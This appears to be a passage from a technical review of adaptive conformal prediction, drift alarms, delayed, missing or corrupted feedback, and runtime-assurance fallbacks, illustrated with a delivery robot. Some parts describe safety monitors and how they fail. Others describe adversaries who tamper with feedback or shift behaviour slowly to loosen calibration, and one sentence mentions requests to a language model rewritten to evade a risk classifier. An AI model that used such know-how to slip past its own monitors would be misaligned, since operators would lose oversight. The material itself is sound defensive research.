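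Some of the alarms on real data may have been justified, because Han and Qu don't assume that the streams were free of drift. But they also ran the complete system on artificial data without drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The forecasts overlapped heavily from one step to the next, and the filter kept changing as it learned, so the scores were not exchangeable. CUSUM-type detectors given the same scores from the real data also fired in all 135 runs.

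The delivery robot has this problem if it counts ten checks a second on the same pedestrian as separate outcomes, because one brief stumble is then enough to trigger an alarm. Counting one outcome per pedestrian comes closer to meeting the test's assumptions, but collecting ten outcomes then requires ten pedestrians instead of one second. Han and Qu recommend counting how often an alarm fires on clean data before relying on its guarantee.

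They also found that the response to the alarms did more harm than the errors it was meant to correct. Each alarm made the filter learn faster and reset its estimate of its own uncertainty, and the reset caused the damage. During one difficult episode in the weather data, the alarm fired every five to ten steps, and the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the alarm. A gradual limit on how far any single outlier could move the filter worked much better. On one stream, isolated bad readings more than quadrupled the unprotected filter's error, but raised it by only 15% with the limit in place. The limit didn't help against long runs of bad readings.

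### Small shifts and the price of the fallback

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a system that switched permanently to a fallback when an alarm of this kind went off. The paper appeared in October 2026. Each of 2,000 streams contained 2,000 cases, and the system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 20% or 8% halfway through. The alarm caught the large shift in every stream, after 55 cases on average. It caught the small shift in only 45% of streams, with an average delay of 490 cases. The thousand calm cases before the shift may account for part of the delay.

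The fallback in this simulation failed in 1% of cases and had an extra cost f each time the system used it, measured in units where one failure costs 1. Switching therefore saves money only if

f < failure rate of the system − failure rate of the fallback.

After the large shift, the break-even loss per fallback is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and after the small one it is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. The simulation results matched both figures. For the large shift, the alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41 per stream. With a loss of 0.15 per fallback, the total loss fell from 220 to 182. With a loss of 0.20 per fallback, the total rose to 229, but an operator who counted only failures would still have seen an improvement.

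For the delivery robot, an error is 50 times as harmful as a pause, so f is 0.02. If pausing also fails in 1% of cases, it is worthwhile when more than 3% of actions would lead to a harmful error. The rate is well above 3% after both of deVadoss's shifts. The more serious problem for this robot would be that 55% of small shifts never set off the alarm. If a person has to take over for an hour at each pause, f could be high enough to make the alarm harmful after a small shift.

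### Gradual adjustment, an alarm, or both

Gradual adjustment is better for changes that are small, frequent or brief, as long as the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. If the robot widens its predictions because one pedestrian turned twice, it loses a few seconds, and three straight steps undo the change. Gradual adjustment also responds to a miss rate of 20%, which may never set off the alarm. An alarm is better when the response is disruptive or hard to undo, such as taking the robot out of service, recalibrating its camera or discarding its recorded errors, because a single miss doesn't justify any of these.

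Both methods use the same evidence. If the robot starts with equal belief in both explanations, a ratio of 20 against the model lowers its trust in the model to about 5%. But if the robot discounts old evidence when it updates that trust, the lifetime limit on false alarms no longer holds, so the robot should calculate the alarm's ratio separately.

A robot that uses both the adjustment and the alarm should steer by the adjusted circle but count misses of the original 0.5 m circle for the alarm. At the festival, adaptive conformal inference with the larger step size brings the miss rate of the adjusted circle close to 10% again long before the 23 outcomes that the alarm needs. If the alarm counted those misses, it might never go off, even though the robot was using much larger circles than its engineers planned.

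The same problem arises if the alarm's own threshold adapts. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that updates its threshold after completed runs. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor flagged only 29% of failing runs when it updated after every run, probably because the high scores of failed runs had pushed the threshold above the scores of many later failures. Updating only after successful runs increased the detection rate to 94%, with false alarms in about 8% of the successful runs. For the delivery robot, this means that errors recorded on ice should not affect the alarm's threshold until an engineer has decided that they count as normal.

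## Learning from outcomes that are late, missing or misleading

The delivery robot's updates and alarms depend on learning what happened after each prediction. So far, it has always learned the correct outcome one second later. Other systems may wait weeks for an outcome, never get one because they did not act, or receive a false report.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Even a one-second delay matters at ten checks a second, because the robot draws ten circles before it learns whether the first one missed. Suppose its step size γ is 0.05 and it rolls onto black ice, where every finite circle misses. Without a delay, its circle would become unlimited after three misses, and seven hits would make it finite again. With the delay, twelve circles miss before the robot draws an unlimited one. As their outcomes arrive, these misses lower the working level to −0.44, which leaves the robot without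 a usable circle for nearly ten seconds.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version of the rule that avoids this overshoot. It applies each outcome to the level that produced that prediction:

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where τ is the delay, counted in outcomes. For the robot, τ is 10. The rule then amounts to ten separate copies of adaptive conformal inference, each handling every tenth prediction. No copy draws a new circle before it knows how its last one turned out, so its level never falls below −γ. The price is speed, since each copy learns only once a second. On the black ice, the robot would miss 30 times in three seconds before its circles became unlimited.

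The long-run guarantee also becomes τ times weaker. With γ = 0.05, the largest possible gap between the average miss rate and its target grows from 19/T to 190/T after T outcomes. The robot then needs about half an hour, instead of three minutes, to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, and five hours if γ = 0.005.

El Halabi and Brandt tested the rule on simulated prediction errors, with a target miss rate of 10% and delays of 1 to 40 steps. In some tests, the errors changed abruptly and returned to normal 800 steps later. Longer delays generally made the hit rate fall further after a change, but how long it stayed low varied less regularly with the delay. The table shows how many steps the hit rate over the latest 100 outcomes took to return to 89% after falling below it.

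| Change in the errors | Delay of 1 | Delay of 5 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 20 | Delay of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average shifts by four standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 128 | 119 | 114 |
| Spread doubles | 136 | 162 | 165 | 195 | 223 |
| Spread grows eightfold | 132 | 165 | 133 | 155 | 143 |

One reason may be that the researchers chose the best step size separately for each delay, and the longest delays got larger steps. The measure also hides differences, because a burst of misses stays in a 100-outcome average for 100 steps, however quickly the prediction sets recover. For a robot, how far the average falls matters more, because it reflects how many people end up outside their circles.

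The usefulness of a late outcome depends on how long conditions last. If the delivery robot crosses a patch of ice in eight seconds and gets its outcomes after ten, it will draw large prediction circles when it is already back on dry pavement. In simulations where the errors were independent and conditions stayed the same, the delay made no difference. When each error resembled the one before, results depended mostly on the delay divided by the errors' memory, which is the number of steps in which their correlation falls to about 37%. Once the delay exceeded the memory, the best step size was usually much smaller because the outcomes no longer described current conditions. The ratio explained less of the results when the errors switched at random between two regimes.

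A system whose outcomes arrive late can look for earlier evidence. El Halabi and Brandt describe a method by Wang and Hyndman that predicts part of a forecast's error from the errors of shorter-range forecasts. The robot could similarly check where a pedestrian is after 0.2 seconds.

### Caution that hides its own evidence

A stationary robot can still watch pedestrians and check its circles, but it gets no evidence about predictions that depend on its own movement. Suppose that on a narrow pavement, the robot predicts that an oncoming person will make room if it keeps rolling. An error is 50 times as bad as a pause, so the robot needs 98% confidence to keep rolling. On an icy day, several people fail to make room, and its confidence drops to 90%. It then pulls over for everyone, so it gets no evidence about whether they would have made room, and its confidence stays at 90% even after the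 ice melts.

To escape, the robot has to keep rolling occasionally while it is still in doubt. Suppose people make room 90% of the time if the ice is still there and 99.5% of the time if it has gone. The robot could keep trying until it either fails once or succeeds 30 times in a row, a streak that is 20 times as likely without ice. If the ice is still there, the robot will make about ten attempts on average, adding about 38 to its total expected loss. If the ice has gone, the expected loss from each later encounter will be 0.25 instead of 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the trials are worthwhile when the robot expects to meet about 60 more people. Rolling slowly would make an error less harmful and so reduce the expected loss from the trials.

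At a road crossing, where the penalty for an error is 5,000, the same trials would incur about 4,800 in penalties if conditions were still bad. There, the robot should ask a person or collect evidence without acting, for example by watching whether cars stop for other people.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies the same problem in language models that answer a question or reply "I don't know". Users rate the answers as right or wrong. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, the rating shows how every threshold up to 0.8 would have done, because each would have allowed the same answer. If the model abstains, it learns nothing about those thresholds.

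The method keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds and draws one at random for every question, favouring those with good records. A low threshold can therefore be drawn again after a bad period. The loss is about 1 for a wrong answer and about α, the target error rate, for an abstention, so the method also penalises permanent abstention.

In one test, a second language model chose the questions after seeing the system's past decisions. It began with only hard questions, which made the system abstain often. It then mixed hard questions that the system was overconfident about with easy ones that it was underconfident about. Across 15,000 questions, the system still kept its error rate below the 20% target.

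In a test with 60,000 questions and a target error rate of 10%, the actual rate reached 13.8% when four-fifths of the questions came from the harder of two collections. This is within the guarantee, which, for 1,000 thresholds and a test of this length, limits the excess to about five errors per 100 questions with 95% probability.

### When a system checks only the cases it defers

The opposite problem arises when a system learns the true answer only if it does not act. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a battery-powered sensor that sends difficult cases to a more accurate model on a server. The server's answer shows whether the sensor would have been right. When the sensor decides for itself, nobody checks the result, so it can keep making the same confident mistake indefinitely.

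Gangrade and colleagues' remedy is for the sensor to randomly send the server a share p of the cases it could have decided itself. It then catches a faulty decision rule after about 1/p mistakes on average. Over a million cases, checking 1% means up to 10,000 extra requests and about 100 mistakes before the sensor discards the rule, while checking 0.1% means up to 1,000 extra requests and about 1,000 mistakes. They prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If mistakes grow no faster than T^μ over T cases, extra requests must grow at least roughly as fast as T^(1−μ) in the worst case.

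*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to prediction sets. In each round, the system either issues a prediction set or requests the true answer, but never both. It requests the answer with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the planned number of rounds. Over a million rounds, it makes about 10,000 requests, or one in 1% of rounds.

Each answer lets the system calculate how well every candidate threshold would have done. A threshold scores better if it includes the true answer, and better still if it is also tight. The system divides each threshold's loss by the probability of asking, so with a 1% chance of asking, each answer counts 100 times and the estimated total losses are right on average. The system then draws its threshold for each prediction at random, favouring those with lower totals.

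The exponent −1/3 comes from balancing the cost of asking against the cost of learning slowly. Let ε be the probability of asking, M the number of thresholds and η the learning rate. Compared with the best fixed threshold, the expected loss is at most

ln M/η + εT + ηT/ε.

The middle term is the cost of the questions. With the best choice of η, the other two terms add up to 2√(T ln M/ε), which falls as the system asks more often. At ε = T^(−1/3), both costs grow in proportion to T^(2/3). Dividing by T gives the guarantee

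expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a level that the operator chooses. With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, the shortfall is at most 4.7 percentage points, so an operator who needs 90% coverage should set β to 94.7%. One of those points comes from counting every question as a miss. After only 1,000 rounds, the possible shortfall is 47 points, so the guarantee is of little use for short runs.

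Asking only about doubtful cases leaves confident mistakes undetected. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing the questions adaptively cannot improve their worst-case guarantee, although it may help when the data have a pattern.

One study tested its method on a classifier that sorts requests to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. When the requests had been rewritten to evade detection, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The method received the true category for about 5% of requests, while adaptive conformal inference received it for all of them. The method's prediction sets contained the true category about as often as those of adaptive conformal inference and were only somewhat larger.

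The proof assumes that the sequence of cases, however difficult, is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the system does. Pedestrians react to a robot, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to a robot moving among them.

### Outcomes that only sometimes arrive

Outcomes can also go missing for reasons unrelated to caution, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) studies robots that learn from an expert who answers only some of the time. It corrects for missing outcomes by dividing the step size by the probability of seeing the outcome. If the delivery robot sees one outcome in four, each outcome it sees moves its working level four times as far.

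This works only if the robot knows the probability and misses are no more likely to go unseen than hits. Suppose the true miss rate is 20%, but the robot sees 95% of the hits and only half of the misses, because people who swerve often disappear behind the van. The miss rate among the outcomes it sees is 11.6%. That is so close to its 10% target that the robot would hardly enlarge its circles.

A tracking camera can create another gap if it searches for the pedestrian only inside the predicted circle. When the person leaves the circle, the robot can detect the miss but cannot measure the error. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) addresses this kind of feedback. Its method can evaluate every possible set size after a hit, and after a miss it can still infer that all smaller sets would have missed. The rule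 that directly adjusts the radius also works here, because it needs only hits and misses. A method that recalculates the radius from recent errors does not work, because the largest errors are missing from its data.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) builds prior knowledge into the updates while keeping a long-run coverage guarantee. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) covers systems that try several options to raise the chance that at least one succeeds, and that receive results only for those options. It shows that the simple adaptive update meets its target success rate on average, even under distribution shift.

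| Method | What the system learns | How it copes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Hit or miss, but only in some rounds | Adds prior knowledge to the updates |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether an answer was right, but only if it gave one | Tries thresholds at random and applies each rating to all thresholds that would have acted the same way |
| Yang and colleagues | Hit or miss, and the true outcome after a hit | Tries set sizes at random and infers what other sizes would have done |
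| *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* | Results of the options it tried | Uses the simple adaptive update |
| Skalse and colleagues | The true outcome, but only when it asks instead of predicting | Asks at random |

The guarantees tighten at different speeds. The possible excess in Lee and colleagues' method shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Halving the shortfall in Skalse and colleagues' method takes eight times as many, because the system never receives the outcomes of its own predictions.

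### A monitor that learns from every run

Some systems get just one outcome per task. A robot arm stacking blocks, for example, either succeeds or fails. *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which appeared in November 2026, uses that outcome to update a monitor's risk scores and alarm threshold.

The robots in the study run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor is a small neural network that uses the model's internal signals to estimate the risk that the run will fail. Engineers train it on early runs and then freeze everything except its last layer, 130 weights that combine the network's features into a score. After each run, the monitor recalculates these weights to fit the outcomes so far, with slightly less emphasis on older runs. A penalty keeps the weights close to their original values while there are few outcomes.

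The researchers tested the monitor on 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms. Each test began with one task and then switched without warning to another task or, sometimes, to another version of the model. They measured how often the monitor gave a failing run a higher score than a successful run of the same task, where chance is 0.5. After the switch, the rate was 0.536 for a frozen monitor, so moving its alarm threshold could not have helped much. The rate was 0.656 for the monitor that kept updating its last layer.

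The improvement took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. A monitor retrained from scratch on the new task, using the exact time of the switch, scored 0.613 overall, which suggests that the earlier runs still held useful information. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse than the frozen one, scoring 0.56 compared with 0.62.

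Switching tasks is a severe test because each task had its own version of the model, so the frozen monitor then had to read signals from a network it had not been trained on. In simulations with changes such as dimmer light or a moved camera, the updated monitor outperformed the frozen one on four of five sets of tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.05.

The alarm threshold should be updated only after successful runs. Adaptive conformal inference raises the threshold by 0.045 after a run with an alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after a run without one, so that alarms occur in 10% of the runs it counts. If it counts every run, it also raises the threshold after correct alarms. When a third of all runs fail, a monitor limited to alarms in 10% of runs can catch at most 30% of the failures, which is why the monitor caught only 29% in simulation when it updated after every run. Counting only successful runs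 limits false alarms but not correct ones, so detection could rise to 94%.

The better rule still raises more false alarms when two changes happen at once. When the light was dimmer and the objects were recoloured, it raised false alarms in between 19% and 37% of successful runs.

It would also fail if every alarm stopped the robot. A stopped run has no chance to succeed, so no alarm would ever be counted as false. Each success without an alarm would lower the threshold by another 0.005, until every run set off the alarm. In the study, alarms never stopped a run. An operator whose alarms do stop the robot could let a random share of the flagged runs continue, where this is safe, and give their outcomes more weight.

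### False reports

The same paper also tested the monitor with faulty outcomes. Its score on the real runs fell by 0.036 when a fifth of the outcomes were wrong, by 0.060 when half were missing, and by 0.021 when outcomes arrived five runs late. In the simulations, where outcomes were more plentiful, wrong ones did more harm than missing or late ones.

For an adaptive threshold, false reports matter because the rule controls the reported miss rate. Suppose a faulty sensor turns 5% of the delivery robot's hits into misses and 5% of its misses into hits. If m is the true miss rate, the reported rate is

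0.95m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.05 + 0.9m.

The rule holds the reported miss rate at 10%, so the true miss rate falls to 5.6% and the circles are larger than necessary. If more than 10% of the reports are wrong, even an unlimited circle produces too many reported misses. The working level then keeps falling, and the long-run guarantee fails.

Errors in the other direction make the robot overconfident. If its camera loses track of half of the people who leave the circle and records them as hits, a reported miss rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

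An operator who knows how often reports are wrong can correct for it. If misses and non-misses are each misreported 5% of the time, a target of 14% for reported misses gives a true miss rate of 10%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) presents two methods that allow for any pattern of false reports, including deliberate ones. One uses known properties of the threshold to filter reports, and the other compensates for the errors. On real data with corrupted reports, calibration and prediction set size were both much better than with standard methods.

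The operator can estimate the error rate by having a person review a random sample of encounters on video from another camera, because the robot's own camera may be misaligned. Anyone who can tamper with the reports should not be able to predict which encounters the operator will check.

### Changes too slow to notice

Someone who can influence what the robot sees may also mislead it even when every outcome it records is correct. Suppose a group of people walk more erratically each day, so that the robot's prediction errors grow by 2% a day. The circles grow with them, and the miss rate stays near 10%. After 70 days, the radius has grown from 0.5 m to 2 m, and a circle blocks the whole pavement. The group could also walk in an unusually predictable way until the circles were very small, then suddenly change direction. The long-run guarantee would hold in both cases.

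Limits on the radius, such as a 0.4 m minimum and a 2 m maximum, also restrict how far anyone can shift it. But they don't signal a problem, and the radius could stay at one of them for a long time.

To detect a slow change, the operator needs a reference that does not adapt, such as the alarm's count of how often people end up outside the original 0.5 m circle. If errors grew by 2% a day, about 25% of people would fall outside that circle after three weeks. Engineers could then test the robot on a closed course with known movements. If its predictions there were as good as before, people's behaviour on the street would probably be the cause.

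The operator can also limit how quickly the robot becomes less cautious. The radius could move freely above its minimum, while the minimum could fall by no more than 1 cm a week without an engineer's approval. This limit gives the operator time to check the reference, but it is not enough alone, because a patient attacker could still lower the minimum from 0.4 m to zero in 40 weeks. It also means the robot will take longer to benefit when predictions really do improve. Increases in the radius should have no such limit, because the robot has to respond to real ice within seconds.

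## Turning lower confidence into slower and safer action

When the delivery robot's circles grow or its alarm goes off, it has to change what it does. It can stay further from people, slow down, check its plan more often, ask a person, hand over to a simpler controller or stop. Each response works only under certain conditions.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
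| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider margins | A path that still satisfies them | On a narrow pavement, no such path exists |
| Lower speed | Correct figures for reaction time and braking | The robot takes longer to stop than it calculated |
| Shorter plans, checked more often | Fresh observations and enough computing power | The robot also looks less far ahead and reacts too late |
| Asking a person | Someone who answers in time, and a safe way to wait | The answer comes after the danger |
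| Backup controller | A situation from which it can still recover | It takes over too late |
| Full stop | A place where standing still is safe | People walk into the robot or cannot get past |

Rahaman and colleagues' safety proof assumes that their planner finds an acceptable path at every step. The planner can widen its margins before any prediction has failed. It measures a sign of changed conditions, which in their test was the average sideways speed of nearby agents, and generates artificial prediction errors typical of that speed. It then sets the margins from these errors and adds an allowance for how far they may differ from real ones. In ten shifted environments, the planner met its 90% coverage target with almost no safety violations. The method depends on engineers knowing in advance what to measure.

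The order of the responses can vary. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose a similar sequence for operations such as supply chains. When a warning signal crosses its limit, the system narrows the range of permitted actions. If the signal persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must approve its actions. An order for new stock can often wait for approval, but a robot moving at 1.1 m/s travels 11 metres in the ten seconds a remote helper might need to understand the scene. The robot therefore has to slow down or stop before requesting help, especially if the helper is also looking after other robots.

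### How much to slow down

Suppose the robot predicts that a pedestrian will be 3 m ahead of it. It needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². At speed v, it travels 0.5v metres before braking and v²/(2 × 1.5) = v²/3 metres while braking. The highest speed from which it can stop at the edge of the circle is the solution of

0.5v + v²/3 = 3 − radius.

| Radius of the circle | Safe speed | With a 0.2-second reaction time | With half the braking power |
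| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 2.1 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.8 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 3 m | Stop | Stop | Stop |

A circle four times as wide only halves the speed. More frequent checks shorten the robot's reaction time, which recovers some of the lost speed. But the robot also brakes less well on ice. The circle describes only the pedestrian's movements, so the robot has to measure its own braking separately.

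The calculation also assumes that the circle is valid until the robot has stopped. The robot takes 0.5 + 2.1/1.5 = 1.9 seconds to stop from 2.1 m/s, but its circle only shows where the pedestrian will be in one second. It needs another circle for two seconds ahead, which will usually be larger. Otherwise it should drive no faster than 0.75 m/s, the speed from which it can stop within one second.

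For the same reason, a "shorter plan" should mean that the robot carries out less of each plan before checking it again, while still planning far enough ahead to be able to stop.

### Adjusting the decision instead of the circle

Larger circles can make a robot slow down because of errors that don't affect it, such as a wrong prediction about someone on the far side of a square. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip prediction sets and adjust the decision directly. A single number, λ, sets how boldly the robot acts. After each outcome, the robot computes

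λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the loss from its latest decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is the average loss the operator accepts, and η is the step size.

For the delivery robot, λ could be a speed limit in metres per second. Suppose the loss is 1 if the robot, while moving, comes within half a metre of a pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.5, one such close pass lowers the speed limit by 0.49 m/s. Each encounter without a close pass raises the limit by 0.01 m/s, so it takes 49 such encounters to undo the reduction.

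The method's guarantee requires the decisions to be "eventually safe". This means that there is a cautious setting, λ_safe, and a number of steps, K, with the following property: if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever other people do. The K steps allow for the fact that even a very cautious robot can't change course instantly. Under this condition, after any number of steps t from K onwards,

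average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The proof adds up the updates, as the proof for adaptive conformal inference does. The new step is to show that the condition keeps λ at or above λ_safe − Kη.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, and at 0.25 m/s or less it has at most one close pass in any 50 encounters. The last term is then (1.25/0.5 + 50)/t = 52.5/t. It takes 5,250 encounters to guarantee that no more than 3% of them are close passes.

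Not every system can be eventually safe, because there may be no safe action to fall back on, whereas a prediction set can always be expanded to include every possible outcome. For example, if the loss also counted people who walk into a stationary robot, a full stop might not keep it below 2%.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on video of pedestrians crossing a university campus. A simulated robot had to cross the same area, and the method adjusted how strongly the robot's planner avoided people. They reversed the sign of λ for this experiment, so a larger value means more caution. As before, getting too close to someone makes the robot more cautious.

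| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Closest distance to a person | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Conformal decision theory | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal decision theory | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | No |
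| Conformal decision theory | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | No |
| Conformal decision theory | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | No |
| Always very cautious | – | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

The step sizes of the two methods are in different units, so they can't be compared. With a step size of 50, the robot became cautious too slowly when people came near, and it collided. With adaptive conformal inference, the robot sometimes collided because the prediction sets grew too slowly for it to swerve. At other times the sets left no path at all, so the robot stood still and pedestrians ran into it. This second kind of collision may be less common in reality, because the pedestrians in the test were recordings and couldn't step aside.

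The operator's target in this test was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 m and still collided, so meeting the target did not make the robot safe. The method helped by reacting quickly when someone came close. The results come from a single scene.

### Safety filters that tighten after errors

A safety filter checks every action that a controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety rule. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures how much safety the robot has to spare. Suppose h is the distance to a person beyond a required minimum. The filter then requires

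rate of change of h + a × h ≥ 0.

With a = 1 per second, the robot and the person may approach each other at up to 2 m/s when there are 2 m to spare, but only at up to 0.5 m/s when there is 0.5 m to spare.

*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) adds λ to the left side of this rule and adjusts λ with conformal decision theory. As before, a lower λ means more caution. At λ = −0.3, the two speed limits fall to 1.7 and 0.2 m/s. If there is only 0.2 m to spare, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s, which is impossible if someone is standing right behind it.

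In the same campus scene, a robot with a fixed filter was in collision with someone in 13 video frames. Adjusting the filter often and in large steps reduced this to 2 frames and made the trip only 0.2 seconds longer. With still larger steps, the filter sometimes found no permitted action. Engineers therefore have to test for both the smallest and the largest step size that works.

Better predictions alone would not have prevented every collision. Even when Huriot and Sibai gave the fixed filter everyone's true future positions, the robot was in collision in 11 frames because it couldn't follow its planned speeds exactly.

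### Reacting more strongly to dangerous errors

Adaptive conformal inference takes no account of how much harm a miss does. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the response depend on the harm. They replace the 1 that stands for a miss in the update with

1 + β × severity,

where severity runs from 0 for a harmless miss to 1 for the worst possible violation of a safety limit, and the operator chooses β.

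With a target miss rate α of 10%, a step size γ of 0.05 and β = 5, a harmless miss lowers the working level by 0.045, as before, and nine hits undo it. The worst miss lowers it by 0.295, and the robot needs 59 hits to recover. In the long run, safety violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and their average severity over all steps is at most α/β, here 0.02.

The proof assumes that an acceptable action always exists. To meet this assumption, Wu, Ong and colleagues suggest keeping a recovery action in reserve, such as emergency braking for a car or hovering for a drone.

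The rule was tested on four simulated control problems, designed so that pursuing good performance pushed the system toward breaking its safety limits. In one of them, a car had to climb out of a valley. With α at 10%, the car broke its limits in 1.5% of steps, compared with 6.0% under the ordinary rule, and its performance score was about 7% worse.

But the ordinary rule with a stricter target of 1% broke the limits in only 0.9% of steps, and it caused less total harm and had a slightly better performance score than the cost-aware rule at 10%. In this problem, much of the cost-aware rule's apparent benefit came from being more cautious in general. An operator should therefore compare it with a stricter ordinary target before adopting it.

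### Handing over to a simple controller

When wider margins and lower speed aren't enough, a simpler controller can take over. Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex controller while it runs and overriding it when necessary. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a fast, possibly learned controller normally drives the robot. A decision module switches to a simple, trusted controller if the robot is about to enter a state that the simple controller might not be able to recover from.

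*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with two alternatives. A safety filter keeps more of the original controller's behaviour, but it must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and its corrections can switch on and off rapidly near the safety limit. Blending mixes the commands of the two controllers, giving the trusted one more weight as danger approaches. This makes movements smoother, but the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a pedestrian and the other steers right, an equal mixture steers straight towards the pedestrian.

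The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, uses a monitor that checks whether any controller, however bad, could take the robot out of the safe states within two decision periods. Cao and Bansal's filter hands over control when the worst state near the predicted one is too dangerous.

An earlier study, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), worked out this switching point for a parcel robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. About 1.2 million simulations from different positions and angles showed that the simple controller could reliably bring the robot back as long as the robot stayed within 0.68 m of the path. The simple controller took over at 0.63 m because the robot could move up to 0.05 m before the next check.

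On a simulated track with sharp corners, a poorly trained controller strayed up to 2.75 m from the path when used alone, and up to 0.94 m with the simple controller as backup. The 0.94 m deviation was within the 1 m limit but larger than the analysis had predicted, because the simulated paths used in the analysis had not included such sharp corners.

The 2026 study shows how much the look-ahead matters. In an idealised simulation, where the robot responded instantly and without wheel slip, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept it within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. On a real robot with deliberate steering faults, the same look-ahead let it stray by as much as 11.4 m. Looking half a second ahead prevented most violations, and looking three-quarters of a second ahead kept the robot within 0.7 m in every test. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average, so computing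 time was not the obstacle.

### When the fallback is not good enough

A timely handover doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner sometimes gave faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a forbidden area. These commands could be harmless to other traffic, so an ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of them, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. Their own monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission. If not, it rejected the command, and the car slowed down and stayed in its lane. This raised the completion rate to 73%.

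They then analysed 30 missions that still failed. The fallback had started in all of them. In 24, the car broke a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in only nine. A more sensitive monitor would have helped in some cases, but most needed a better fallback, such as one that could change lanes or plan a new route.

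Looking further ahead helped up to a point. When the car looked one step ahead, it used its fallback about 17 times per mission and succeeded in 52% of missions. With four steps, it used the fallback about five times and succeeded in 72%. Increasing the look-ahead to eight steps made almost no further difference.

These results mean engineers should test the delivery robot's fallback by itself. They can start it at random moments on a crowded pavement and record how often the robot avoids trouble. If the fallback fails in 20% of these tests, faster detection can't bring the failure rate below 20% in similar situations unless it also gives the fallback an easier starting point.

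### Returning to normal speed

A robot that uses the same limit for slowing down and speeding up can switch between the two indefinitely. Suppose it drives slowly whenever the radius of its circle is above 1 m. As before, a miss adds 7.2 cm to the radius and a hit removes 0.8 cm. One prediction in ten misses, as the operator intended.

| Prediction | Outcome | Radius afterwards | One limit: 1 m | Two limits: 1 m and 0.8 m |
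| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 0.990 m | Normal | Normal |
| 1 | Miss | 1.062 m | Slow | Slow |
| 2 to 8 | Seven hits | 1.006 m | Slow | Slow |
| 9 and 10 | Two hits | 0.990 m | Normal | Slow |
| 11 | Miss | 1.062 m | Slow | Slow |
| 12 to 18 | Seven hits | 1.006 m | Slow | Slow |
| 19 and 20 | Two hits | 0.990 m | Normal | Slow |

When it checks ten times a second, the robot with one limit slows down and speeds up once every second, even though nothing around it has changed. Engineers call this chattering. It wears out motors and makes the robot hard for pedestrians to predict.

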